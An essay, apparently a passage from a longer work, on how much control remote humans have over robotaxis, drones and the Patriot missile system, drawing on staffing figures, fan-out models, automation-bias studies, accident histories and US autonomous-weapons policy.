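*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, lists companies' average one-way delays as roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500 at May Mobility. Waymo's average was 150 for staff in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines, who make up about half of its remote staff. The senator's office considers this spread a serious risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote advice. When the car has stopped and the person needs several seconds to look at the scene, another tenth of a second hardly matters. It could matter if the car is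 moving and the advice concerns a gap in traffic, and then the car's own checks have to catch the error.

### When contact fails

Driverless road vehicles have to reach safety without help if the connection breaks. Waymo says its cars can continue driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Aurora's trucks are meant to leave the freeway or make a similar manoeuvre, and Motional's cars are meant to come to a controlled stop. These procedures demand more of the software than a drone's fallback of hovering or climbing, because a car that simply stops in traffic creates a new danger.

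During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of busy streets. SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* takes this as a sign of how much the cars rely on a robust internet connection. Waymo said that month that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm. With lights out across the city, so many requests arrived at once that staff fell behind. If that is right, the problem was too few staff rather than too little bandwidth.

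### How many people watch how many cars?

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per person, but each person covered fewer moving vehicles because some would have been charging or parked. The fleet had grown to 4,488 by November, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), so the ratio may have changed.

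Waymo's staffing figures rule out routine remote driving, but they don't quite prove that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without asking for help. *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, a commentary republished by Human Progress, argues that they do. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 1 minute 45 seconds for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly trips. That is too little time to drive a taxi across a city, but if an answer takes 20 seconds, the staff could still answer five requests on every trip.

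Markey's office reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how many remote interactions they have, and only they know the number. Motional did say that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent. This shows that its software improved at one kind of problem, but we can't work out the number of interactions from a percentage.

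Chinese companies are also reducing staff per car. According to the Human Progress commentary, regulators there long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, but have since loosened the rule. In Pony AI's *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), the company's technology chief, Tiancheng Lou, said that the number of vehicles per remote assistant had risen significantly and that this had lowered costs. He gave no ratio for the company's 2,000 taxis. NBC Palm Springs (2026) reports that a California state senator has proposed a bill to set ratios for remote operators.

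### What remote assistance can miss

Remote staff can give wrong advice, and the car may follow it. According to Markey's office, the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies had said their software would disregard dangerous advice. A likely weakness is that the software can check whether a path is clear more easily than whether the person has correctly judged what a bus is doing, since the car requested help because the software was uncertain about the bus.

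A worse problem arises if the car's software makes a mistake but does not flag the situation as uncertain. Waymo's remote staff do not watch the cars continuously, so they have no reason to check a car that has not requested help.

This may have contributed to Waymo's freeway problems, although the published accounts don't say whether the cars requested help. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that the company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, stopped them in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, and resumed them in late July. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that cars entered closed freeway lanes at least eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then updated the software, but within days three more cars drove into lanes marked off with cones.

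California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company paused freeway rides everywhere. Waymo also recalled its whole fleet to correct the software. A second recall covered cars that did not stay stopped for police directing traffic by hand. Waymo says the latest incidents on the US 101 freeway caused no injuries or collisions. Its service still provides more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets.

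A remote driver watching the road would probably have noticed a row of cones. But people in constant control would make other errors, and watching every car would take a great many drivers.

### Why the taxis don't fit the pattern

| Vehicle | Signal time, there and back | Picture while moving | Who normally steers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submersible on a 3 km cable | 0.00003 s | Continuous video | Person |
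| Untethered submersible, 10 km away | 13 s | None, or an occasional still | Computer |
| Lunokhod | 2.6 s | One frame every 3 to 21 s | Person |
| Perseverance | Minutes | None live | Mostly computer |
| Waymo taxi | About 0.3 to 0.5 s | Video available | Computer |

The submersibles and rovers fit the working rule that a person can keep a task only if the link carries the data and the person's response arrives in time. Lunokhod fits too, because it moved slowly over motionless ground and its driver had plenty of time to respond. The rule limits what a distant person can do, but it doesn't determine which of the possible tasks a person will do. Those possible tasks include many of a taxi's.

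Emergency braking often leaves too little time for a remote driver to respond. If a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, and the car needs about 14 metres to stop once the brakes engage, they must engage within about 0.8 seconds to avoid a collision.

| Who brakes | Time until the brakes engage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard computer | 0.2 s | Stops 8 metres short |
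| Person in the car | 1.0 s | Hits at 22 km/h |
| Remote driver with a delay of 0.3 s | 1.3 s | Hits at 35 km/h |

The reaction times are assumptions, but they show that a remote driver with a perfect link would at best match someone in the driving seat. Most of the computer's advantage comes from reacting faster than a person, provided that it recognises the pedestrian. A remotely driven car also needs to brake and find a safe place to stop on its own whenever its connection freezes. Doing this reliably in traffic requires much of the technology of a driverless car.

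The computer does the rest of the driving because paying remote drivers would cost too much. A person could steer remotely while the car handled emergencies, as in the shared control that researchers have tested, so reaction time doesn't rule out remote driving. Waymo's cars drove about four million miles a week in February. At an average of 15 miles per hour, that means nearly 1,600 cars were moving at any moment. Each would need a remote driver, and Waymo had 70 remote staff on duty.

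Companies also argue that computers are safer because they don't get tired, drunk or distracted. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. The company made this comparison itself, and only with people behind the wheel, not with remote drivers. The gap with remote drivers might be wider, since delay and a limited view make driving harder.

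Remote driving makes commercial sense when a service needs only a little of it. In Las Vegas, staff of the German company Vay use the mobile network to drive rental cars to customers and collect the cars afterwards. Customers drive themselves in between, so one remote driver can serve several of them in a shift.

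## When the link works, how much control does the operator have?

A taxi company can put one person in charge of dozens of driverless cars because the cars seldom need help at the same moment. When several do, some have to wait, however good the link is. Even an operator who responds at once may have little real control if the machine has already suggested an answer and the operator has no time to check it.

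### How many vehicles can one person handle?

The standard estimate is known as fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, build it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up. Then

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

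If a survey drone can fly for five minutes before it needs new instructions, and the operator takes one minute to give them, the fan-out is (5 + 1) / 1 = 6. The operator spends a minute on each of the other five drones and gets back to the first as its five minutes run out.

This works only if the drones need help one at a time. If three need it at once, the second waits a minute and the third waits two, and more may join the queue. The table uses the same averages but assumes both times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution, the usual assumption for queues.

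| Drones | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before the operator responds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 10 s |
| 4 | 60% | 39 s |
| 5 | 72% | 60 s |
| 6 | 81% | 85 s |
| 10 | 98% | 251 s |

With six drones, a drone's average wait for the operator is longer than the minute the operator takes to help it. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites earlier studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. In this example, the operator passes 70 percent with five drones.

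Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone waits a minute and a half, the estimate falls from six to three. This waiting time also includes periods when the operator hasn't noticed that a drone needs help.

Neglect time depends partly on the operator. Someone who doesn't trust a robot will check it sooner than necessary. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In the study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle. The less accurate the operator's estimate was, the further the actual number fell below the theoretical maximum.

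### What happens when people supervise several drones

Cummings and Mitchell tested 12 people, most of them officer cadets or serving officers. In two half-hour sessions, each person supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to attack air defences. The aircraft flew themselves, but the person had to change the plans when something unexpected happened, 7 times in the easier session and 13 in the harder one.

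Most of the waiting, 63 percent in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one, occurred because people didn't notice that an aircraft needed them. Some people forgot to give an aircraft its next order and left it circling, or let it fly into a danger area. Taking all the waiting into account reduced the predicted number of aircraft per person by 36 to 67 percent, depending on which of four displays people used.

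Comparisons between the displays are tentative because only three people used each one. One display highlighted busy periods up to 15 minutes ahead and recommended schedule changes to avoid them, but its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected aircraft that needed immediate help. Accepting a recommendation also sometimes created a new conflict later.

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gave six experienced drone pilots a headset that showed a three-dimensional miniature of a city with their drones moving through it. The simulated drones inspected buildings by themselves for seven minutes, while the pilots dealt with problems such as lost satellite navigation. Three times per session, the researchers paused the simulation, hid the display and asked the pilots what was going on.

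| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points inspected in total | 198 | 382 | 482 |
| Score on questions about the drones' status (maximum 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload the pilots reported (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

The total was best with 15 drones, but the pilots knew much less about which drones had stopped, and why, with 10 or 15 than with 5. Their role changed too. With 5 drones, one pilot rerouted them to finish the smaller buildings first, but with 15 he had little attention left for anything except safety. Another pilot said that "10 will be pushing it, 15 I only do in a simulator."

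Output per drone may instead have declined because there were only 532 points to inspect and 15 drones covered most of them. Six pilots are also too few to establish a limit, and their scores varied widely.

The number of drones can change during a flight, such as when some crash or a colleague hands over a group. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and people had to name its colour. After a small reduction in the number of drones, people tended to report a higher workload than if the number had stayed the same, as though the effort of the previous clip had carried over. Sudden increases of eight or more drones made their answers less accurate. Software could easily detect a missing drone, so the test measures how well people track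 a group rather than how well they would do a real job.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The largest well-documented test had far more vehicles. DARPA funded field exercises at US Army urban training sites in which one person, the "swarm commander", directed a mix of drones and ground robots. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions.

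In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, the commander could assign a task to many vehicles with one command but didn't steer them. Adams compares the job to that of an American football quarterback, who picks a prepared play and adjusts it. A drone with a low battery requested a replacement and flew back without involving the commander. The commander's periods of overload typically lasted three to five minutes, often during problems such as winds of 29 miles per hour.

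The test shows that one person can assign work to a hundred vehicles, but it doesn't show whether that person could also check the vehicles' decisions. Suppose each vehicle needs approval for one action every ten minutes, and the commander needs 20 seconds to look at the picture and decide. A hundred vehicles would then create 33 minutes of work every ten minutes. One person could handle at most 30 vehicles, with no time for anything else.

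"One person" also leaves out the rest of the team, including the people who charged batteries and put the vehicles out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team in the same programme that divided its work among five roles. Its commander set the objectives, and a separate operator commanded the swarm.

### Launching many drones

In combat, people can launch far more drones than they can supervise. A drone with a stored route and no link takes up none of its operator's time after launch. As interaction time approaches zero, the number of drones per operator in the fan-out formula grows without limit, but only because nobody is supervising them. Russia launches thousands of long-range drones a month, but this is little evidence of how many drones a person can control.

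A large group of drones is a swarm only if the drones exchange information and adjust to one another. Otherwise, each drone follows its own plan. CSIS found in early 2025 that Ukraine had tried swarming only in small experiments. According to an article from the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, autonomous drones in the war still needed a rigid mission plan and couldn't adapt their tasks to a changing mission without a person's input.

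A pilot can fly only one first-person-view drone at a time, and terminal guidance hardly changes this. On a 10-kilometre flight at 20 metres per second, software that takes over for the last 500 metres frees the pilot for 25 of the 500 seconds. The fan-out, or the number of drones one pilot can handle, is therefore 500 / 475, or about 1.05.

Interceptors may be the exception. The Ukrainian defence ministry gives a figure of 95 percent automation for them. If that means the operator has to work for only 5 percent of the flight, one person could in theory direct up to 20 interceptors, provided no two needed attention at once. But the ministry's figure may not refer to time.

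### Software that ranks the vehicles

If operators fail to notice a vehicle that needs their help, software can direct their attention to it. FleetAgent, which Peng and colleagues designed for driverless cars, gives each car's planned path an urgency score. A score of 0 means safe and efficient, 5 means safe but inefficient, and 10 means immediate danger. A language model also writes a short explanation, so an operator who switches to that car doesn't have to work out the situation from scratch.

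On recorded traffic scenes, FleetAgent had 19.9 percent fewer failures to identify when a person should intervene than a general-purpose model given the same scenes as text. The researchers created many of the bad driving plans by replacing a human driver's path with an unsuitable one, and these plans may not resemble the mistakes of a real driverless car. They report no trial with operators, so it isn't known whether the scores help people respond sooner or better.

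FleetAgent took 4.4 seconds on average to produce an answer, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 61 metres in that time. The score can help with a car that is stuck or about to take a poor route, but it comes too late when a pedestrian steps into the road. FleetAgent also relies on the car's own list of objects, so a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may get a low score, and the operator will then look at other cars first.

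Xu and colleagues' interface relies less on ranking and combines the miniature city with a flat map, a list of alerts and warning sounds. An early version zoomed in on a selected drone and followed it, but pilots said this made them lose track of the others, so the final version zooms more gently. The pilots liked the final version, but the researchers didn't compare it with an ordinary screen, so they couldn't measure how much it helped.

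### Accepting the machine's suggestion

Software that directs people's attention also influences what they believe. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion more than its accuracy justifies. People may overlook a problem because the machine hasn't flagged it, or follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both errors in 1999 with students in a simulated flight task. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right. When it failed to announce an event, they missed the event about 40 percent of the time, while students without the aid missed about 3 percent. When it gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. Trained crews might do better, but military experience suggests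 that training can also make the problem worse.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, an American air defence system that fires missiles from the ground, is a useful comparison with uncrewed vehicles because its crew works close to the radar and launchers, without a long or fragile link between them. It has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if a person approves, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it.

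On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's display showed the Tornado as a radar-homing missile coming straight at the battery. The computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, and the descending Tornado matched them.

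The battery crew had about a minute to decide. The system sent the Tornado an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the jet's equipment for answering had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second type of query. Its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew had no wider picture of the aircraft in the area. They fired, as the rules allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

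Commanders then tried to give people more control by keeping the launchers on standby, so that a battery in automatic mode couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. This failed less than two weeks later, as described in *Patriot Wars* by Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

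An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair because the board knew the outcome and the officer did not.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) attributes the shootdowns partly to automation bias. The Army had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system without question, although tests had shown that it sometimes misclassified aircraft. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some skills for tracking aircraft had "atrophied" because training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years.

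The Tornado's loss can be explained without bias. A sceptical crew would have seen the same symbol, received no answer to the same query and had the same minute to decide. Nearly all the information they could have used to check the computer came from the computer itself. In the F/A-18's case, the officer's command worked but did something other than what he intended. More willingness to doubt the machine might have helped in both cases, but the crews also needed independent information, more time and a clear indication of what the system would do next.

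The Patriot's error rate depends on whether it is measured per engagement or per friendly flight. US Patriots fired on nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of their engagements were mistakes. But the Defense Science Board (2005) counted about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft during the campaign, so Patriots shot down one friendly aircraft for about every 20,000 flights. When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1, even rare errors can make up a large share of engagements, so an operator who sees a warning has more reason to doubt it than the system's overall accuracy suggests.

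Aircraft can still be mistaken for missiles. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both crew members ejected safely.

### When automation improves control

The Patriot also provides some of the best evidence for automation. The Defense Science Board judged its missile defence a substantial success. The Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was protecting, and none caused damage or deaths. Hawley, who had warned against automatic mode since the system's early years, accepts that a ballistic missile leaves too little time for people to control each step. The Board still wanted operators to have more control, because future crews might face missiles and aircraft at once.

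Automating the steering can also leave a person with more attention for judgment. Olsen and Goodrich describe an experiment in which people drove a robot while doing mental arithmetic. With more automated driving, they solved many more problems and drove slightly better, although there were few participants. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the most automated display, which armed and fired weapons unless the person objected within 30 seconds, had the smallest loss of predicted capacity. That loss measures waiting, not how reliably people vetoed the wrong strikes. If the computer announces two strikes together, someone who needs 20 seconds to check each one can finish checking only one before the 30 seconds run out.

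People who steer by hand also make many mistakes, as did the remote drivers in Las Vegas and the officer who misread a Lightning Bug's instruments. In both cases a machine could have done the steering while people still decided the vehicle's purpose, much as terminal guidance steers a drone to a target its pilot has marked.

Whether this gives the operator more control depends on how the owner uses the time saved. In the earlier example, with four drones that each work alone for five minutes, the average wait was 39 seconds. If better software doubles that to ten minutes of working alone, the wait drops to 19 seconds. If the owner then doubles the number of drones to eight, the wait rises to 65 seconds, and the operator has less control than before the software improved.

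## Do technical limits decide, or do institutions, law and money?

An owner can reduce an operator's control by giving them more drones to handle, without changing the data link. People who study uncrewed vehicles disagree about how much such choices matter. Some expect links, sensors and computers to determine whether a person or a machine steers. Others think people return to the controls whatever engineers plan, or that the organisations that buy the vehicles decide. If technology determines the division of work between person and machine, two owners with similar aircraft and links should divide it similarly, and the division should change when the link does.

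### An anomaly of open skies

The journalist Kelsey Atherton made the technological argument in 2018, calling remotely piloted vehicles "an anomaly of open skies". American drones could work as they did over Afghanistan and Iraq because they faced no hostile aircraft or radio interference. A better-equipped enemy would jam their radio links, leaving too little bandwidth for live video. A distant pilot can't steer without video, so the vehicle would have to steer itself while the pilot supervised it by exchanging short messages with it.

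DARPA planned for this in CODE, a programme for drones that work together under jamming. Its developers could count on no more than 50,000 bits per second back to the human commander. Scharre told Atherton that this might carry a snapshot every other second, which allows about 12 kilobytes per picture. By Shannon's formula, a link 20 million hertz wide could sustain that rate until the jamming was about 580 times as strong as the signal. In the earlier example, where the jammer is beside a target 10 kilometres from the operator, a drone would reach that point about 400 metres from the target. Real radios do much worse, but an operator who can no longer steer may still be able to look at a picture and refuse a strike.

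Atherton was right about the jamming, as Ukraine showed from 2022, but the prediction about control has held up less well. Engineers there developed terminal guidance and terrain matching because radio links kept failing. They also turned to fibre-optic cable and low-orbit satellites, and by September 2026 most of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used had a pilot connected by cable. Jamming ruled out one kind of link, but armies could still choose between another kind and onboard control, depending on range, payload, price and the supply of pilots.

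Air defences give an army a reason to use cheaper or faster aircraft, but not necessarily to remove the pilot's control. In March and April 2025 the Houthis in Yemen shot down seven American Reapers in about six weeks. A Reaper that steered itself would have been just as slow and just as visible on radar.

### Mindell's case against steady progress

David Mindell, a historian and engineer at MIT who has helped develop underwater vehicles, told IEEE Spectrum in 2015 that there is "no natural kind of progress" from riding in a vehicle to steering it from a distance and finally leaving it to itself. Many accounts of robotics assume this sequence. Soviet spacecraft of the 1960s and 1970s were more automated than American ones, mainly because Soviet computers were less advanced. NASA's digital computers gave the Apollo astronauts finer control over the landing.

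MIT News' *Robots and us* gives his undersea example, in which engineers had long expected fully automatic submersibles to be the next step, but better underwater communication made them less useful because even a little contact with people made a vehicle more effective. Military drones also fit his argument. The Predator of 1995 did less by itself than the Lightning Bug of 1964 because a satellite link made it possible to put a pilot back in control.

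Mindell applied the same reasoning to cars, but his forecast has failed. He expected fully autonomous cars only in niches where little changes, such as college campuses, military bases and Disney World, and he asked who had demonstrated one safer than a human driver. Waymo's cars now drive on ordinary city streets, and the company's own comparison with human drivers offers an answer to his question.

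He was more accurate about why people would still be needed. He argued that full autonomy assumes engineers understand the task and its surroundings before the trip begins, and that people who are present notice things nobody foresaw. Waymo's trouble with coned-off freeway lanes was a failure of this kind, but the company did not respond by putting drivers back in its cars.

Whether the taxis refute Mindell depends on how his claim is read. MIT News reports his view that the most advanced vehicles still have a driver or pilot somewhere in the network. If a staff member who answers an occasional question counts, the taxis are no exception, but then almost no vehicle could be. In Mindell's preferred design, which he called the "perfect five" after the middle of Sheridan's ten-level scale, the computer acts if a person approves. A Waymo car does not fit that design, because it brakes, turns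 and changes lanes without waiting for approval.

His examples may also differ from taxis in how much of the total cost goes to a skilled operator's pay. That share is small for a Moon landing, a deep-sea expedition or an airline flight because each costs so much, but it is large for a taxi ride.

### Secret money and captured pilots

Ehrhard, in his history of American military drones, gives more weight to organisations. He estimates that the intelligence agencies provided more than 40 percent of all US spending on uncrewed aircraft between 1960 and 2000, twice as much as the next largest contributor. They had a political reason to avoid risking pilots. The Soviet Union put the captured U-2 pilot Francis Gary Powers on trial in 1960, and the affair wrecked a summit between President Eisenhower and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Cyrus Vance, a senior Pentagon official, later said the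 government would "never again allow a Francis Gary Powers situation to develop".

This motive alone was not enough. The Air Force and the CIA both backed Red Wagon, a $70 million project for a new reconnaissance drone, but Harold Brown, the Pentagon's head of research, blocked it to protect the budget of a crewed spy plane. The National Reconnaissance Office then used secret funds to modify four target drones for just over $1 million. The drones were ready for use 91 days after the contract, and the project became the Lightning Bug.

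The drone also needed a command willing to take it on. Ehrhard quotes an officer who briefed Air Force commands on it in 1962 as saying that the head of Tactical Air Command, which flew fighters, "wanted no part of unmanned aircraft". Several offices in Strategic Air Command also declined before its director of operations accepted on the spot. That October, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force's chief of staff, stopped a drone mission when the launch aircraft was already taxiing with its drones. The drone's supporters wanted to keep it secret for flights over the Soviet Union.

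When China shot down an American reconnaissance drone in November 1964, the story reached the front page of the New York Times but caused little controversy. With no pilot to capture, the flights carried little political risk. The United States also ended them for political reasons, as President Nixon prepared to visit China, though by then satellites could do much of the same work without entering anyone's airspace.

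These decisions determined whether the United States would have reconnaissance drones and where it would fly them, but had less effect on whether a person steered them. A remotely piloted aircraft would have met Vance's condition as well as one following a stored route, but no communications link of the 1960s could carry a useful picture back from deep inside China. Ehrhard himself also blames inaccurate navigation for holding drones back.

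He also thinks the secret money did harm in the long run. Because outsiders paid, the Air Force never built up supporters from the flight line to the chief of staff, and its drones had few defenders once the money ended. Rivalry between the two commands produced prototypes in the 1970s but no lasting force.

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command to bring the Pentagon's drone operations together, according to Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Two months later, officials were still setting near-term deadlines for organising it, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). If Ehrhard is right, a command whose budget and promotions depend on autonomous systems will press for more of them, regardless of how well the data links work.

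### Two ways to land nearly the same aircraft

The US Air Force and Army chose different ways to control closely related aircraft. In the 2000s General Atomics, which built the Predator, developed a somewhat larger version for the Army, later called the Gray Eagle. Enlisted soldiers direct it mostly by keyboard and mouse, and it takes off and lands by itself. A radar beside the runway measures the aircraft's position, and the autopilot corrects its path. Until it retired the Predator in 2018, the Air Force used officers trained as pilots, who landed it with a stick while watching the view from its nose camera.

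The Army and the Air Force had access to the same manufacturer, satellites and landing technology, so technical limits alone can't explain why they chose different people to operate drones. The Army didn't want to use scarce helicopter pilots for the job, and automatic landing let it train soldiers who had never flown. The Air Force had plenty of pilots and a tradition of putting them in charge of aircraft.

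That tradition is only part of the explanation, because the Air Force also owned Global Hawk, which landed automatically from the 1990s. The Predator began as a demonstration project and went to war almost at once. Commanders kept asking for more patrols, which left few aircraft or crews free for fitting and testing an automatic landing system. The Army started later and could include automatic landing in its original requirements.

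Manual landing appears to have caused some aircraft losses, though it is hard to say how many. By March 2009 the Air Force had lost 70 Predators, 55 of them to equipment failure, operator error or bad weather. These figures cover all phases of flight and don't count landing accidents separately.

In 2004, before the Gray Eagle entered service, Kevin Williams reviewed military drone accidents for the FAA. Human factors played a part in about two thirds of the Predator's accidents but only about a fifth of those involving the Shadow, a small Army drone that also landed automatically. Automatic landing could explain the difference by preventing pilots' mistakes, but so could other factors, such as an unreliable engine. Frequent engine failures lower the share of accidents that involve human error, even if pilots make just as many mistakes. If one type of drone has 10 accidents per 100,000 flight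 hours and 7 involve human error, the share is 70 percent. If another type has 30 accidents and 6 involve human error, the share is only 20 percent, although people contribute to almost the same number of accidents.

The Shadow is also much smaller than the Predator and takes off from a catapult. Comparing the Predator with the Gray Eagle removes some of these differences, but the Gray Eagle is a later design with a different engine, and the two services trained their crews differently and flew different missions. Accidents per flight hour can also mislead, since an aircraft that stays up for 20 hours lands less often per hour than one that flies for five. A fair test would compare landing accidents per landing, in similar weather, between aircraft of the same model with and without the automatic system.

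Automatic landing doesn't protect against other faults, either. A Gray Eagle crashed in California in 2011 after a faulty chip kept commands from reaching some of its control surfaces.

The Air Force eventually adopted automatic landing on the Reaper, beginning with tests in 2018. The system lets a distant crew land the aircraft over a satellite link despite the signal delay, so the Air Force needs fewer people at the airfield near the war.

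### What a person costs

Removing the crew from an aircraft saves money even if a pilot on the ground does all the flying. Schroer writes that a Predator could stay up all day on about 600 pounds of fuel, while an RC-135, a large crewed reconnaissance jet, burned nearly 300,000 pounds and needed three tanker aircraft. The RC-135 does a different job, with a large crew and far more equipment. But a plane that needs no seats, oxygen or pressurised cabin can be smaller, and Schroer estimates that it can stay over its target three to five times as long as a comparable crewed aircraft.

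Moving the pilot to the ground saves fuel but not wages, so owners who run many vehicles have a reason to automate even with a perfect communications link. In February 2026, nearly 1,600 Waymo cars were moving at any moment. Giving each one a remote driver at an assumed $25 an hour would cost about $350 million a year, or $17 a trip. Seventy remote staff at the same rate would cost about $15 million a year, or 74 cents a trip. This saving is a stronger reason to automate than the phone network's delay of a few tenths of a second.

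Money can also favour human control, as it does for NASA's costly Mars rovers. A pilot may be the better choice for a cheap drone if the alternative is a camera and computer that cost more than the aircraft. In Ukraine, wages don't reflect how scarce trained pilots are, because enemy fire kills them and their replacements need weeks or months of practice. This scarcity favours terminal guidance even where jamming is light.

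### What the Pentagon requires

The main American rule on who may choose a target is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and a commander can exercise judgment by deciding to launch. *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (Providence, 2024) says that the policy has never required a person in the loop, although many people believe it does and Pentagon officials have often told audiences so.

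The directive divides weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further human help (quoted in Gubrud 2015). A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. According to an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, the autonomous category excludes "fire-and-forget" bombs and drones that circle until the right moment to strike a target that a person designated beforehand.

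An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from several senior officials before formal development and again before the military uses it. The directive exempts some supervised defences against sudden or massed attack, a category that fits Patriot's automatic mode against missiles. As Lawfare points out, it doesn't ban any type of weapon. The deputy defence secretary can also waive most of the review for urgent military need. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review.

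Under the 2012 text, if communications failed or deteriorated, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles were allowed to attack only targets that an authorised person had already selected. The text also required testing to show that weapons would complete an attack within the time the commander intended, and otherwise break it off or request further instructions from the operator.

| What the drone does after losing its link | Likely category in the 2012 text | Senior review |
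|---|---|---|
| Follows the object its pilot marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Flies to a building that planners chose before launch | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Searches an area for any armoured vehicle | Autonomous | Yes, unless waived |

The last row is less certain than it looks, because a person could select a "specific target group" as well as a single target. The 2012 definitions also counted some homing weapons that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous, if tactics made it likely that only the selected targets would be in view. An officer who sends a drone to attack three tanks seen in a wood an hour earlier has arguably selected a group, but that is much harder to argue if the order is to attack any tank within 10 square kilometres. Gubrud objected that weapons classed as semi-autonomous could go ahead without the special review, including those meant to kill people.

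The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported that its core was unchanged. The new version extended the testing requirement to cover the area of an attack as well as its time. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the additional design limits and review requirements but criticised changes to the definitions. A former official whose office rewrote the text wrote in War on the Rocks that many people in the Pentagon had wrongly believed the original prohibited autonomous weapons. This misreading may have held back more projects than the directive itself did. The same official cited the jamming of remotely piloted vehicles in Ukraine as one reason the military needs weapons that use AI.

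On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another update to the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that his memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, and required a review every year afterwards. Previously, the directive had no fixed schedule for revision. The memorandum also told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and reversed several of the previous administration's oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

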